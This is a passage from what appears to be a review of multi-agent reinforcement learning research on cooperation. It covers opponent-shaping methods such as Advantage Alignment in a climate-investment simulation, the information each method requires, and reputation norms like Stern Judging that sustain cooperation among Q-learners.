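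If the agent reads its co-players' policies instead of their past moves, the table quickly becomes too large to use. At a grid spacing of 0.1, the formulas give an upper bound of about 2.4 billion entries for matching pennies, and Fung and colleagues could not fit that version in memory.

Their experiment used single rounds of matching pennies and a history of two, three or four past actions. They report that learning time grew roughly in line with the bound. This narrow check had three runs per setting and varied only the length of the history, so it didn't test the effect of more states, actions or players. The bound is also an upper limit for a method that learns about each situation separately. Neural networks can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones, which is how M-FOS could learn the Coin Game at all.

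### Companies, investors and climate risk

The bleak results for larger groups concern one or a few shapers among naive learners. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* tested a group in which every agent uses Advantage Alignment, the method that multiplies an agent's past advantages by its co-players' current ones. The setting is InvestESG, a simulated economy that runs for 100 years, by default with five companies and three investors. Each year investors choose which companies to fund, and companies choose how much of their capital to spend on mitigating climate change. The probability of each type of harmful event, such as a drought, is

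$$P_t=\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}+P_0$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\lambda$ is now the effectiveness of that spending, and $\mu$ sets how fast the risk grows. A company bears the whole cost of its mitigation, while every company benefits from the lower risk. For a simplified version of the game, the researchers proved that this creates a dilemma only for some values of $\lambda$. If mitigation is too ineffective, it isn't worthwhile even for the group. If it is effective enough, companies do it out of self-interest. In between, it benefits the group but not the company that pays.

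The default settings produced no visible dilemma. Agents behaved much the same even when the researchers gave investors an overwhelming reward for funding companies that mitigate. When the researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective, the same reward increased the economy's total wealth, so selfish agents were now missing a better outcome. But InvestESG had calibrated the original value to estimates of what limiting warming would cost, so the experiment is better evidence about learning algorithms than about climate policy.

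In the modified game, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than any group of ordinary PPO learners and divided it more evenly among companies. Both kinds of agent reached about the same final risk, close to the lowest possible, but the Advantage Alignment agents spent much less on mitigation. They spent only when the risk was rising, whereas the PPO agents spent erratically and too much. This overspending is strange because selfish agents in a social dilemma should spend too little. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better timing and coordination rather than from overcoming the temptation to free-ride.

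Two other differences complicate the comparison. All the Advantage Alignment companies shared one network and all the investors another, while each PPO agent had its own. Sharing made PPO worse, so the researchers compared the better version of each method. They also found that Advantage Alignment has a temporary bias towards cooperation. Early in training, an agent's value estimates lag behind its improving policy, so its past advantages are positive on average. The extra term then rewards whatever helps the co-players, much as training on the sum of all rewards would. This bias fades as the estimates catch up.

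In ten runs per setting, Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten agents. PPO agents trained on the summed reward no longer found the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. So shaping can work in a group of ten when every agent learns with the same shaping rule, a different situation from the one Souly and colleagues studied.

### What each method has to know

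The table shows what an agent uses during training in each of the main methods. "Estimated" means the agent can infer its co-players' policies from their actions. The last column gives the largest number of agents in one game in the experiments described so far, whether or not the method succeeded.

| Family | Method | Co-players' parameters | Co-players' rewards | Co-players' actions | Changes rewards | Largest group |
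|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | LOLA | Yes, or estimated | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Shaping | POLA | Yes, or estimated | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Shaping | M-FOS | In matrix games | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Shaping | Shaper | No | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| Shaping | COALA-PG | No | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Shaping | LOQA | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Shaping | Advantage Alignment | No | Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
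| Peer incentives | Gift action | No | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| Peer incentives | LIO | Yes, or estimated | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Peer incentives | LASE | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Peer incentives | DRIVE | No | Yes, as reported | No | Yes | 12 |
| Peer incentives | Contracts | No | No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Influence | Basic influence reward | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Influence | Influence with a learned model | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
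| Influence | Reciprocator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The methods that need the least information have other requirements, such as a supply of learners to train against. Most experiments with larger groups use methods that change rewards, but a designer who controls the rewards has already solved part of the problem. No method in the table has been tested with more than a dozen agents at once.

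### Meeting strangers

All these results might be worse if the agents faced unfamiliar partners. Shapers that evolve in a fixed group, or companies that share a network, never have to predict what an unknown agent will do. In the earlier tests with unfamiliar partners, Shaper and M-FOS agents did much worse with each other than with agents trained by the same method, and the most cooperative Advantage Alignment harvesters did poorly among greedy ones.

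Even two reciprocators can fail to cooperate if they follow different conventions. In the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b$. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners playing this game repeatedly reliably learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two players using this strategy recover from an accidental defection after one round of mutual defection.

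If one of these players meets a tit-for-tat player, a single mistake by either starts a three-round cycle in which each exploits the other once and then both defect. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, each averages 0.67 per round, compared with 2 under steady cooperation. Without mistakes, each strategy cooperates indefinitely with a copy of itself, so a test of that kind would not reveal the problem.

Agents that can leave their partners can also respond to defection by doing so. In Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), *Defection at First Sight*, agents with no prior information about their partners learned to stay with anyone after the first interactions. Later they left defectors and stayed with cooperators. An agent still has to meet each defector to identify it, which is a serious handicap in a large population. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*,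 found that direct experience alone couldn't sustain cooperation, particularly in large societies. Letting as few as one other agent observe each game led to robust cooperation across population sizes.

### Reputation in large populations

Reputation turns such observations into an incentive. Suppose an agent that refuses to help gets a bad reputation, and its next co-player sees that reputation with probability $q$ and refuses to help in turn. Cooperating costs $c$ now and protects a benefit of $b$ in the next game, so it pays if

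$$\gamma q>\frac{c}{b}$$

Geng and colleagues derive this condition for Q-learners. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.96$, reputations need to be visible only about 35 per cent of the time. The condition doesn't depend on population size. Each game still has two players, and a refusal affects only the agent with the bad reputation, so reputation avoids the loss of influence that limits a shaper in a large group.

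Learners may not find this equilibrium on their own. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Q-learners in a 2021 experiment by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues learned to cooperate only when the population included some agents with fixed strategies or when the learners received an added reward.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports more encouraging preliminary results. He trained 500 Q-learners, pairing them at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each saw its own reputation and its co-player's. A central system updated the reputations according to a social norm, a rule that judges an action partly by whom it affected. The table shows which actions earn a good reputation under each norm.

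| Norm | Cooperating with good | Defecting against good | Cooperating with bad | Defecting against bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

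Under both successful norms, an agent gets a good reputation for defecting against a co-player with a bad one. Under Image Score, punishing a defector damages an agent's own reputation. Under Shunning, an agent that meets a co-player with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever it does, so bad reputations spread. Geng and colleagues did find cooperation under Image Score, but their agents always defected against co-players with bad reputations and only had to learn how to treat those with good ones.

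Cooperation also had a tipping point. At first, agents that discriminated by reputation competed with agents that always defected, but once enough agents discriminated, the rest of the population quickly followed. This threshold was lower under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Populations were more likely to reach it when the learning algorithm had noisier updates or a learning rate that depended on how often a situation came up. Geng and colleagues similarly found that learners escaped from mutual defection sooner when they updated from fewer games at a time, because chance fluctuations were larger.

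Chiva Gil's three-page abstract describes early work in which a central system assigns public, accurate reputations. In a game such as Cleanup, the system would have to judge a course of behaviour instead of a single move. He plans to study such games, as well as agents that pass on reputations themselves and may lie. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, already let reputations form without a central judge, but their method also adjusts agents' rewards according to reputation, so it does not rely on information alone.

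Someone must also choose the norm, and in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) a central agent does this. It watches a sample of games and picks the norm for the next ones, with the rate of cooperation as its reward. It learned to keep cooperation high, but with few observations it could not tell which strategies the population was using and had to choose norms more cautiously. The choice of norm also affects who benefits. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided Q-learners into groups and found that Stern Judging sustained both cooperation and fairness, while some other norms for judging behaviour within and between groups led to unfair outcomes.
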